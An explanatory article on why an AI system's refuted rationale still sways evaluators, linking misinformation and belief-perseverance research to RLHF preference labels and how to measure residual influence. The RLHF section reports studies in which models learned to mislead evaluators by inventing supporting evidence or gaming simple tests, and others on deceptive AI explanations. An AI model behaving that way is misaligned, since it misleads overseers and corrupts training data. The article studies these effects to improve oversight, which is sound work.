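# The Lingering Influence of a Wrong AI Rationale After It Is Refuted

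## An answer, its rationale and a later refutation

When an AI system says that a medical claim is false or that a piece of software is correct, it usually gives reasons, called its *rationale*. Readers who cannot check the answer themselves often rely on the rationale. Sometimes the rationale is wrong, and a colleague or a second AI system later points out the mistake. The lingering influence of a wrong rationale is whatever effect it still has on the reader's judgment after that correction. The subject belongs partly to psychology, which studies how people give up a belief once its support is gone, and partly to AI safety, because developers train and test their systems using *evaluators*, the people or models that judge whether an AI system's answer is right.

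A reviewer must decide whether a function, a short piece of code, correctly removes duplicates from a shop's list of customer numbers. Most of the function's work happens in a library routine, code by another programmer that the reviewer has no time to read, so the reviewer asks an AI system. The AI answers that the function is correct because the input list is always sorted, which puts equal numbers side by side and ensures that no duplicate is missed. A later critique shows, from how the rest of the program fills the list, that new customers are added at the end whatever their number, so the list is not always sorted.

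A *critique* is a message from a person or model that points out flaws in an answer. It is a *refutation* only if it shows that the rationale or the answer is wrong. Many critiques are mistaken or irrelevant. This one refutes the AI system's rationale, but the reviewer still has to give a verdict on the function.

### How verdicts become training data

A verdict on one function matters to one shop, but AI developers buy verdicts in bulk and train models on them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, annotators rank different outputs of a language model by some criterion. Second, where several annotators ranked the same output, the developers combine the rankings. Third, they use the rankings to build a reward model, which can score any output by the same criterion. Fourth, they adjust the language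 model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Other methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the last two steps and train the language model directly on the rankings.

Each recorded verdict is a *preference label*. Developers collect labels because, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Typically the annotator sees two responses and marks a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects offered eight levels of preference, then reduced each mark to a choice of A or B before training. Hesitant and confident verdicts therefore become the same label, and in a close case a slight leaning can decide which response is preferred. Lambert adds that the chosen answer need not be correct, as long as it looks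 better than the alternative.

People still do some of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions workers on outside platforms who help with preference selection. AI models also produce labels, and Lambert describes the balance between human and AI labels in the latest systems as unknown. The evaluator may therefore be a person or an AI model.

Mistaken verdicts do more harm as training labels than elsewhere, because training pushes a model towards whatever earned approval. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", a preference for fluent wrong answers, among the common errors in preference data. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such errors. In one task, a small language model chose an answer to a question about a long passage and argued for it, and evaluators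 had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After training on a reward that imitated human verdicts on such arguments, the model was hardly more accurate, but evaluators accepted its wrong answers 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0%. It had learned, among other things, to select or invent supporting evidence.

Their second task resembles the reviewer's. Computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Because these evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models were small and the reward in the programming task was a stand-in for real labels, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the mechanism requires only an evaluator who can be persuaded.

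Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers assume a label records a preference the annotator already holds. Behavioural research suggests that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations are salient. When they removed the least consistent annotators from datasets of human ratings, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their concern is mainly with questions of value, and they accept that clear differences in quality probably yield sound labels. Whether a function removes duplicates is a question of fact, but a reviewer who cannot establish the answer also has to form a verdict from whatever is available, including the AI system's rationale.

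### Why evaluators lean on the rationale

The AI system's reasons would hardly matter if the reviewer had read the library routine. They matter when checking takes more time or knowledge than the evaluator has. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts on answers to competition mathematics problems with and without the model's written justification. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test judged 83.6% of the answers correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification added. Three AI models, made to reply without reasoning first, went from 55.0% to 84.8%. The gap between the two groups is partly an artefact, since the researchers had chosen the problems so that unaided models would misjudge about half of them. Still, it makes sense that a justification helps evaluators who would otherwise guess much more than those who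 can work the problem. Evaluators who would otherwise guess are also the least able to notice that a justification is false.

People in that position often rely on the AI system's track record. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants rated their confidence in each of two possible answers, then read a long answer by GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was right most of the time (the true figure was 75%). They then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they read it and again after the research, even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many participants who found nothing against the answer treated that as support for it. One who could not resolve a legal question reported having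 "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

That is a reasonable policy for someone with no better information. Recchia and colleagues suspect that it also explains the good results of an earlier experiment in which people answered hard questions with a model's help. On the factual questions, people were most accurate when they exchanged no messages with the model, and less accurate the longer they talked to it. People who answer when they know and otherwise defer can be more accurate than either they or the model would be alone. But this policy provides no check on the model when the person knows less than the model does.

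Explanations do not reliably help people tell correct AI advice from wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found no evidence that explanations helped people spot errors. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference well within chance.

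### What a correction can attack

In the sorted-list case, a correction could be aimed at the AI system's answer, the reason it gave or the system itself, and the reviewer should respond differently to each.

An attack on the answer shows that the function is wrong. If someone runs it on the list 3, 5, 3 and gets back 3, 5, 3, with the duplicate still there, that one failure is enough, whatever reasons anyone had for believing the function worked. The philosopher John Pollock called this a rebutting defeater, meaning a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion. Most attacks on an answer are weaker than a failed test. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against the answers to common-sense questions. Arguments against an answer lowered its average plausibility rating, on a five-point scale, by about half a point if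 the answer was wrong and by more than a full point if it was right. Right answers started with higher ratings, which explains some of the difference, but a plausible case against an answer clearly moves people whether the answer is right or wrong.

The critique in the example attacks the AI system's argument for its answer. That argument has a premise (the list is always sorted) and a step from the premise to the conclusion (so the function is correct). *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) calls an attack on a premise undermining and an attack on the step undercutting. The critique is undermining because it shows that the list is sometimes out of order. An undercutting critique would accept that the list is sorted but object that the function could still fail on sorted lists, for instance by ignoring the last item. Pollock's undercutting defeater, as described in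 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, likewise gives a reason to doubt the link between premises and conclusion, but no reason to believe the conclusion is false.

An attack on the source challenges the AI system's reliability. Suppose the critique showed that the system had never seen the code that fills the list, or that it approves nearly every function it reviews. The reviewer would learn nothing about the function but would have reason to give less weight to the system's "yes", and to its next one. Beliefs about the source considerably affect how people read an argument. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels such as "human with AI assistance" changed how people judged the reasoning in a comment, and that people were more easily misled by flawed reasoning under labels they favoured.

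A rationale can also change what people think of its source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from science articles, where 30% of the facts were deliberately wrong. Some participants had the full article to check against, while others had only a second AI's explanation of the extracted answer. The group with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, against 71.5% in the group with the article, and rated the system that extracted the answers as more trustworthy (5.4 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale). Yet the two groups trusted their checking material equally. If the sorted-list rationale works in the same way, the reviewer may end up with a higher opinion of the AI system, and a critique of the list's order does not address that opinion.

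The AI system's answer may still be right after its rationale is refuted. The library routine could work in either of two ways. One version compares each number only with the number just before it, so it misses the duplicate in 3, 5, 3 and the function is wrong. The other keeps a record of every number it has met, so it returns 3, 5 and the function is right, whatever the order of the list. The rationale is false and the critique is sound in both cases, but the answer is right only in the second. Concluding from the bad argument alone that the function must be broken is itself a fallacy, known as the argument from fallacy. The critique also does not show that the AI system used the false premise to reach its verdict, because, as Zhu and colleagues note from earlier research, a model's explanation may not reflect the reasoning behind its answer.

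### The question after the refutation

After the refutation, a well-corrected reviewer should reach the same judgment they would have reached without the rationale, which need not be that the function is wrong. Any remaining difference is the rationale's *residual influence*. Knowing that the list can be out of order is not part of this influence, since a reviewer who had learned it from a colleague would also want to know how the function handles unsorted lists. The support that the false claim lent to the answer is what should disappear.

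This failure differs from not taking in the correction. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. A reviewer who does not understand or believe the critique will naturally go on trusting the rationale. The harder case is a reviewer who understands the critique, agrees that the list is not always sorted, and approves the function anyway because it still seems sound. Without the AI system's reasons, that reviewer might have tested a few lists first. The approval alone does not reveal this influence, and it may even be correct if the routine happens to be the one that remembers every number. Detecting the influence therefore requires comparing reviewers who read the rationale with reviewers who did not.

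Anyone who relies on a later critique to correct a first impression assumes that refuting a rationale removes its influence. If that is true, an organisation can let evaluators read the AI system's reasons first, spend its money on finding flaws, and treat a refuted rationale as harmless. Otherwise, verdicts could remain biased even if the organisation caught every false rationale, and its count of refuted claims would make the process look better than it was. Adding reviewers would not remove this bias, because averaging removes errors that point in different directions, and these all favour the answer that the rationale supported.

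A reward model trained on evaluators' choices would learn this bias. A common type, the Bradley–Terry model, takes the probability that an evaluator prefers output A to output B to be e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the scores of the two outputs. Suppose two functions are equally good, but one came with a persuasive rationale that a critic has since refuted, and evaluators still pick that one 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to their labels will score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, when the difference should be zero. The language model would then be rewarded for persuasive rationales, including ones that a critic had already shown to be false.

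## Measuring what remains after a refutation

An experimenter measures residual influence by randomly assigning evaluators to groups that read different things about the same answer. The method comes from psychology, where researchers use it to study the *continued influence effect*, the finding that corrected misinformation still affects people's reasoning. Participants in those studies usually read a short news report, such as one about a warehouse fire, in which a later message withdraws an earlier detail. The experimental designs in this section carry over directly to AI rationales, though none of the experiments used one.

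### Three groups and two formulas

Suppose that all the evaluators see the AI system's answer and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is to be correct. One group sees nothing else, and its average rating is J0. A second group also reads the rationale, and its average is J1. A third group reads the rationale and then the refutation, and its average is J2. Then:

- residual influence = J2 − J0
- share remaining = (J2 − J0) / (J1 − J0)

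If the average rating is 40 without the rationale, 70 with it and 50 after its refutation, the rationale raised ratings by 30 points and the refutation lowered them by 20. The residual influence is 10 points, one third of the original increase.

A developer who collects preference labels should care most about the residual influence, because that is the bias that reaches the training data. The share remaining measures how well the refutation worked. A weak rationale that adds 6 points and leaves 2 after refutation has the same share remaining as the one above, but puts a fifth as much bias into the data.

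Many experiments cannot give both figures. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* (2024) describes the standard laboratory design as comparing people who read a falsehood and its correction with people who read neither. This design measures the residual influence, but it cannot distinguish a strong falsehood that the correction mostly undid from a weak one that it barely changed. Leaving out the group that never saw the falsehood is worse. In *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (2021), Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues had students read about a burglary in which, according to an early message, the thieves took a minivan. Ten of the 43 students whose version never mentioned a stolen minivan still said the thieves had stolen one, presumably because burglars often do. Without that group, the researchers would have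 attributed the corrected students' similar guesses to the misinformation.

Another of their stories, about a minibus crash, illustrates the formulas. An early message said that the passengers were elderly, and a later one corrected it. The students then answered six questions, such as why it had been hard to get the passengers out, and the researchers counted the answers that relied on the passengers being old. Students who never read the claim gave none, and students who read it without a correction gave about 2.73 on average. Those whose correction named the false detail gave 0.81, so about 30% of the effect remained. Those whose correction mentioned the mistake only vaguely gave 2.78, about the same as students who read no correction.

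A small remaining effect is hard to distinguish from zero. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John and then rated how likable he was. One statement described something bad he had done, and for some participants a later message retracted it. An affair with his best friend's wife lowered his likability by 0.74 without a retraction and by 0.15 with one. Kicking his dog in the head lowered it by 1.51 without a retraction and by 0.31 with one. About a fifth of the effect remained in both cases, but only the remainder for the dog-kicking was statistically significant, so the researchers found continued influence only in that case.

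They then ran an equivalence test on the affair data to see whether they could rule out every difference larger than some trivial size, and they could not. Anyone who reports "no significant residual influence" should therefore also report how large an influence the experiment could have missed.

### People who read only the refutation

A critique has effects besides refuting the rationale. In the sorted-list case, readers also learn from it that the list can be out of order, and it probably repeats the claim it refutes. J2 − J0 combines these effects with any remaining influence of the rationale. A fourth group that reads the answer and the refutation but never the rationale makes it possible to separate the two.

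If that group's average, JR, is 35 in the example above because news of the unsorted list lowers confidence by 5 points, then having read the rationale makes a difference of 15 points, 5 more than the comparison with J0 showed. If JR is 50, having read the rationale makes no difference, and the 10-point difference from J0 must come from the refutation itself.

People can be influenced by a refuted claim even if they saw it only in the refutation. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, used the warehouse-fire report, in which an early message blames oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet and a later one says that the closet was empty. Some participants never saw the early message and read only that a closet "reportedly containing" the paint and cylinders had been empty. In two experiments, with 157 and 166 people, this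 group blamed the paint and gas about as often as the people who had read the claim and then its correction. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that people search their memory for possible causes, find the paint, and fail to retrieve the message that ruled it out.

Connor Desai and Reimers left out a never-exposed group, reasoning that hardly anyone would mention paint or gas cylinders unprompted. That reasoning is fair for typed answers. But in the second experiment, participants divided points among listed explanations, and people who had read nothing about gas cylinders might well have given them some points. The experiment therefore cannot measure residual influence in the sense used here.

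Other evidence is more reassuring about people who encounter a falsehood only in its correction. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) note that earlier research found little sign that corrections strengthen the beliefs they target, but they consider this most likely to happen with claims that are new to people. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) tested such claims and found no increase in belief on rating scales, even a week later. Typed answers did show an increase in one experiment, where the scenarios gave people reason to distrust the correction.

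The right comparison depends on the decision an organisation faces. If it is deciding whether to show evaluators rationales at all, with critiques to follow, it should compare J2 with J0. If it will send the critiques anyway and is only deciding whether evaluators should also read the rationale, it should compare J2 with JR.

### An earlier rating by the same person

Separate groups must be large to average out people's very different starting opinions. Many researchers therefore ask each person for a rating before and after, as in the experiments on conspiracy beliefs discussed later. A rating of the bare answer can replace J0, and a rating between the rationale and the refutation can replace J1. If the first rating comes after the rationale, it measures J1 and there is no baseline. No earlier rating can replace JR, because the same person cannot read the refutation both with and without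 having read the rationale.

An earlier rating also cannot show how the person's opinion would have changed anyway. A reviewer who looks at a function again may spot something new, whatever the AI system wrote. Rating can also alter the result. Mickelberg and colleagues describe work by Stewart in which people who rated someone after every piece of information gave more weight to what came last, while people who rated only once, at the end, gave more weight to what came first. Since the refutation comes last, repeated ratings may make it look more effective than it is.

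The results for John only partly fit this. With the dog story, an earlier experiment with repeated ratings found no continued influence, and the later one with a single final rating found some. But two of the three experiments with a final rating also found none. Evaluators who produce preference labels normally give one verdict at the end, so a single final rating is closer to their situation.

### Where a rational evaluator would end up

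Comparing groups shows how far their judgments differ, but some difference may be justified. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a standard to compare them with. In its simplest form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. Odds of 3:1 correspond to a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

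GPT-4 was right 75% of the time in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. An evaluator who knows only that an AI system has this accuracy should give its answer 3:1 odds of being right. If the system then offers a rationale so convincing that it is three times as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one, the odds rise to 9:1, or 90%. If a refutation then shows beyond doubt that the rationale is worthless, the factor of three disappears and the odds should return to 3:1, or 75%.

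The AI system's track record is still evidence for its answer after the evaluator's only argument has been refuted, so the evaluator's confidence should stay above 50%. An experimenter who expected 50% would mistake 25 points of justified confidence for lingering influence. The never-exposed group must therefore see the system's answer and know as much about its record as everyone else.

Evaluators are seldom certain that a refutation is correct. If they trust it only 80%, a simple mixture gives 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 90% = 78%. The 3 points above the baseline are reasonable caution. They are 20% of the 15 points that the rationale had added, which equals the evaluators' doubt about the refutation. In this kind of mixture, evaluators whose trust in the refutation is t should always keep a share 1 − t of the rationale's effect. In the example with ratings of 40, 70 and 50, keeping a third of the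 effect would be rational for evaluators who trusted the refutation about 67%, but biased for those who were sure of it. An experiment therefore has to ask people how much they trust the refutation.

The mixture simplifies by assuming that if the refutation is mistaken, the rationale regains its full force and the evaluator learns nothing else from the exchange. But critics probably find more to object to in wrong answers, so even a doubtful critique should count a little against the answer. A full calculation would have to include how often such critiques appear for right and for wrong answers.

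The calculation also treats a refuted rationale as no evidence, although flawed reasoning may be a sign that the answer is wrong. Suppose the system gives a persuasive but flawed rationale with 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Discovering the flaw then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 20/60, or one third, taking them from 3:1 to 1:1. In this case 50% is the right figure, and an evaluator who went back to 75% would be much too confident. The strength of this signal depends on the system, and a model's stated reasons may not be the ones behind its answer, so a developer would have to measure it on past cases.

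Finally, the 75% may need revising. One refuted rationale should hardly change an evaluator's opinion of a system with a long record, but it could matter a lot for a new one.

### When some continued influence is rational

Readers can't check the claims in the news reports that psychologists use in their experiments. One message makes a claim, another denies it, and the reader has to decide whom to believe. Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen argue in *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (2020) that a person in that position who keeps some belief in the original claim may be reasoning well.

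An undecided reader, at odds of 1:1 (50%), hears a claim from a source good enough to triple the odds. If an equally good and independent source denies it, the odds return from 3:1 to 1:1. If the denial comes from a weaker source and only halves the odds, they fall to 1.5:1, or 60%. The reader is then 10 percentage points above the starting point without having made any mistake.

In *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, an earlier version of the work, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2019) also model the dependence between the two sources, which arises because the second speaks after the first and usually knows what the first one said. The researchers asked 101 people how reliable the sources in four news stories were and how likely each was to make a mistaken statement, and put the answers into the model. After a retraction, the probability the model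 gave the original claim stayed above its starting point, while its estimate of the sources' reliability fell. On this account, continued influence is irrational only if the two sources are entirely independent.

Participants did rate the sources as less reliable once a contradiction appeared. But in the 2020 analysis, many accepted the assumptions that make continued influence rational, and very few managed the complicated revision that the model requires. Continued influence may therefore be defensible without most people having reached it by sound reasoning. The benchmark is also uncertain, because the researchers inferred the starting belief from one group's later answers.

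*Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) tests the rational account more sharply by varying the credibility of both sources. People kept relying on a withdrawn claim when its original source was more credible than the source that withdrew it, but not when the original source was less credible. The account predicts both results. But in the second of two experiments, people also kept relying on the claim when the sources were equally credible, which the account cannot explain. Hey and colleagues conclude that people are partly rational but also make memory errors.

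A later experiment by the same team adds to the evidence that continued influence is an error. In *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026), 435 people read a report whose sources were either journalists or less credible bloggers. Some learned who the source was before each critical message, and others learned it afterwards but still well before they gave their judgments. The source's credibility affected continued influence only in the first group, although a rational reader would take it into account in either case.

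Corrections can also appear to work completely. Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, told 200 Americans about a politician whom one prosecutor accused of taking a bribe and another cleared. Participants rated the likelihood of the bribe at the start, after the accusation and after the correction. Their belief rose by about 8 points and then returned to within 3 points of where it began, whether or not they shared the politician's party. After the correction, average belief did not differ significantly from the predictions of Bayesian models built from each person's own estimates.

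Taken at face value, this leaves nothing for bias to explain, but the test was weak. The accusation added only 8 points, so if a third of its effect survived, less than 3 points would remain, and the study treated differences of that size as a return to baseline. The baseline was also each person's own earlier rating, which brings in the possible tilt towards the latest information. And participants rated the accuser 10 to 18 points less reliable than a typical prosecutor, while the prosecutor who made the correction kept the normal rating. Correcting an AI system's rationale would be harder if evaluators trusted the system's record more than they trusted the critic.

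How far this excuses an evaluator depends on whether they can check the refutation. A reviewer who can open the file and see that new customers join the end of the list has little reason to weigh the critic's reputation against the AI system's, and so has little excuse for keeping any confidence that came from the false premise. An evaluator who has only two conflicting statements about a surgical procedure to go on is much more like the reader of the fire report.

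### How the question changes the result

After choosing the groups, an experimenter must decide what to ask them. Psychologists distinguish questions about the corrected claim ("How old were the passengers?") from *inference questions*, which people can answer without mentioning the claim but may rely on it to answer ("Why was it hard to get them out?"). Either kind can be open (people answer in their own words) or closed (they choose from a list or mark a scale). The shares remaining in the following table come from applying the formula above to published results. For the minibus story, they refer to the correction that named the false detail.

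| Story | Measure | J1 − J0 | J2 − J0 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minibus (Kan and colleagues) | Open inference questions, answers out of 6 | 2.73 | 0.81 | 30% |
| Minibus | Closed question about the claim, % choosing "elderly" | 94.5 | 35.9 | 38% |
| John's affair (Mickelberg and colleagues) | Likability, fall in rating | 0.74 | 0.15 | 20% |
| John's affair | Inference questions, mostly closed | 3.69 | 0.23 | 6% |
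| John's dog | Likability, fall in rating | 1.51 | 0.31 | 21% |
| John's dog | Inference questions, mostly closed | 4.22 | 0.49 | 12% |

The same people reading the same story can thus show quite different remaining shares depending on the measure, although the smaller shares are too imprecise for exact comparisons. Madsen and colleagues found an even larger gap. In all four of their news stories, participants still agreed with statements that fitted the retracted claim, so by that measure they kept too much of it. When asked directly how probable the claim was, they kept too little, giving answers below even the model's starting point.

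Open questions avoid reminding people of the false claim, but the answers are hard to interpret. Kan and colleagues gave no point to an answer that blamed the difficult rescue on the steep embankment, though its writer may still have pictured elderly passengers. They also gave no point to answers that mentioned both the false claim and its replacement. People can also mention a claim without much believing it.

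Closed questions are easier to score, but they include the refuted claim among the answers. The question about the passengers' age offered "young", "middle-aged" and "elderly". Students who knew only that "elderly" was wrong had to guess between the other two or pick "elderly" anyway, the only age the story had mentioned, and 38.1% picked it. In a later experiment, the researchers let people tick several explanations, so those who were undecided could at least show it.

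Connor Desai and Reimers compared open and closed questions on the fire report and got opposite results in their two rounds. In the first, with 78 people answering open questions and 75 answering closed ones, a plain correction significantly reduced mentions of the paint and gas only with open questions. In the second, with about twice as many people, it did so only with closed ones. They suspect that a correction has a real but small effect on open answers, which studies of the usual size sometimes miss. When they asked participants about the correction, only a little over half reported it, perhaps because many did not understand what they were being asked. Experiments need a clear check of this kind so that evaluators who never took in the refutation are not counted as evidence that refutations fail.

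For the reviewer of the shop's code, "Is the list always sorted?" is a question about the refuted claim, and "Is the function correct?" is an inference question. A preference label is a closed-ended answer to an inference question. If an experiment included only questions about the refuted claim, researchers could conclude that the refutation had worked while the labels were still biased.

Labels also record less information than ratings. Suppose every evaluator's confidence goes from 40 to 70 after the rationale and back to about 50 after the refutation, and each approves the function when confidence is above 50. About a third of the rationale's effect on confidence remains. But the labels show all of the effect remaining if the final confidence is 51, and none if it is 49.

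## How the first rationale shapes an evaluator's judgment

By the time a refutation arrives, the evaluator has read the rationale, formed an opinion and perhaps done some checking. The reviewer of the shop's code may have spent half an hour reading other files on the assumption that the list is sorted. The reviewer then has to reject the rationale and also reconsider any conclusions they drew from it.

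### The pull of a first number

*Anchoring* is the pull of a first value or opinion on later judgments. In the best-known demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a meaningless number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10 and 45 in the group whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

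Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number in front of them and move towards a more sensible one but stop too early. People can also produce the starting point themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which is larger if 8 comes first.

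The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility. *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) treats anchoring as a form of priming, in which thinking about one thing makes related things easier to recall. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) gives the example of someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. Considering whether 40,000 could be right makes the person think of expensive cars, such as a Mercedes or a BMW, and these are still easy to recall when the person has to estimate the average price.

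Later studies have not supported either explanation. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, found no signs of selective recall in five experiments using two different methods. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from an anchor. Anchoring itself is well established, and Harris and colleagues call its robustness remarkable, but its cause remains uncertain.

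The wheel experiment is an imperfect comparison for an AI system's rationale. Participants watched the wheel spin, so they knew its number was worthless, and it influenced them anyway. Mussweiler and Strack report that even an absurd anchor of 140 years affected estimates of Mahatma Gandhi's age. If a rationale worked like that, refuting it would achieve little. But an evaluator accepts a rationale because it seems to give a good reason, and might drop it on learning that the reason is bad. A number attached to the answer, such as an AI system's stated confidence of 95%, would be a closer match for the wheel.

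*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of an AI system's bare verdict with the effect of its reasons. In the study, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw the AI system's verdict and could revise their answer. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation, and about half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. The effect sizes appear in an earlier version of the work, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024). A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a wrong explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, more than 40% in each case, though most of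 the influence still came from the verdict.

The quality of the reasons also mattered, unlike in anchoring. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not logically support the verdict than when it did. The difference for true headlines was not significant. This is mildly encouraging, since people who notice bad logic on their own may also respond when a critic points it out. But the explanations came from GPT-3, and bad reasoning from current models, which are far stronger, may be much harder to notice.

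At the end of the session, the researchers told participants that some of the feedback had been deceptive, but they did not ask for new ratings. They measured what people believed after reading a false rationale, but not how much of that belief remained once people learned of the deception.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Psychologists had taken that further step decades earlier, in experiments on *belief perseverance*, the survival of a belief after its original evidence has lost all value. The classic experiments rely on a debriefing, a session in which researchers admit to participants that they deceived them.

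Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments, one with 60 high school students and one with 144 undergraduates, all female. According to Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity, and were falsely told that they had done well or badly. The researchers later told half of the participants that the results had been chosen at random in advance. These participants understood and accepted this, yet those who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those who had been told they did badly.

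In the second experiment, observers who watched the participants perform and overheard the debriefing also kept their impressions of the participants' ability, so wounded pride or flattery cannot be the whole explanation. Evaluators are more like these observers, since they judge somebody else's work. When Ross and colleagues described belief perseverance itself in the debriefing, participants generally lost their false impressions of their own ability.

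Anderson and colleagues then examined whether explaining a claim makes belief in it harder to undo. Stanford undergraduates read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and saw how each had answered five dilemmas with a risky and a cautious option. The successful firefighter preferred risk in one version and caution in the other. In the first experiment, 60 students each read one version and wrote a page explaining the link between risk preference and success. The researchers told two thirds of them that crucial details of the cases were fictitious and that chance had decided which version they read.

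Everyone then predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new dilemmas. After the debriefing, students who had read that risk-takers succeed expected good firefighters to choose the risky option 31.7 percentage points more often than bad ones. Students who had read the opposite expected good firefighters to choose it 5.5 points less often. Ten students who had read neither version expected good firefighters to choose it 19.4 points more often. The discredited cases therefore still shifted predictions by about 12 points towards risk in one group and 25 points away from it in the other.

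In the second experiment, only some of the 60 students wrote an explanation before the debriefing. The table shows the gap between readers of the two versions of the story on three measures, with that gap as a share of the original in brackets.

| Measure | No debriefing, no explanation | Debriefing, no explanation | Debriefing after writing an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted difference in risky choices on the original test | 111.4 | 53.5 (48%) | 74.3 (67%) |
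| Predicted difference in risky choices in new dilemmas | 80.6 | 36.0 (45%) | 67.6 (84%) |
| Predictions about four new trainees | 5.2 | 0.8 (15%) | 3.8 (73%) |

Students who wrote no explanation still kept a substantial part of the belief after the debriefing on two of the three measures, and those who wrote one kept more on all three. The effect of writing was statistically significant on a combination of the three measures. The individual percentages are rough because each group had only ten students. They may also exaggerate the effect of writing, because the students who received no debriefing wrote no explanation either. If explaining the link immediately strengthened belief in it, the gap before the debriefing was larger than 80.6 for the students who wrote, and a smaller share of it remained than the percentages show.

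Anderson and colleagues argue that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. A student who has written that a good firefighter must brave danger to rescue people from a burning building still has that reason after learning that the firefighter they had read about never existed. In interviews afterwards, the students could describe the debriefing accurately and none doubted it, but they thought it had little bearing on whether risk-takers really make better firefighters. One student, who had read the version that favoured risk, predicted that it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

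Some of this may be reasonable, as the researchers accept, because thinking about a fictitious case can draw a student's attention to a real cause that is worth keeping in mind. But the two versions led students to opposite conclusions with equal ease, and those conclusions cannot both be correct.

An AI system's rationale might have the same effect as the students' explanations, because it gives the evaluator reasons to believe the answer. This is an inference, since nobody in the firefighter experiments read someone else's explanation. People may hold on to their own reasons more firmly than to reasons they have read, and a later meta-analysis of corrected misinformation found that false beliefs persist more when people generate reasons for them.

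Another difference is that the debriefing discredited the two cases but left the students' explanations alone, while a critique of a rationale attacks the explanation itself. If the reviewer's only reason for approving the function is that the list is sorted, the critique removes it. But a reviewer who has had time to think may have added other reasons, such as that a library this widely used would surely handle duplicates, and the critique does not address those. On this reading, an evaluator who skims a rationale should be easier to correct than one who has worked out why it makes sense.

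### Checking that favours the first answer

Many evaluators try to check a rationale, but checking may fail to expose a wrong answer because of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. The most direct evidence comes from the experiment by Recchia and colleagues in which freelancers judged GPT-4's answers on law, surgery and Lojban.

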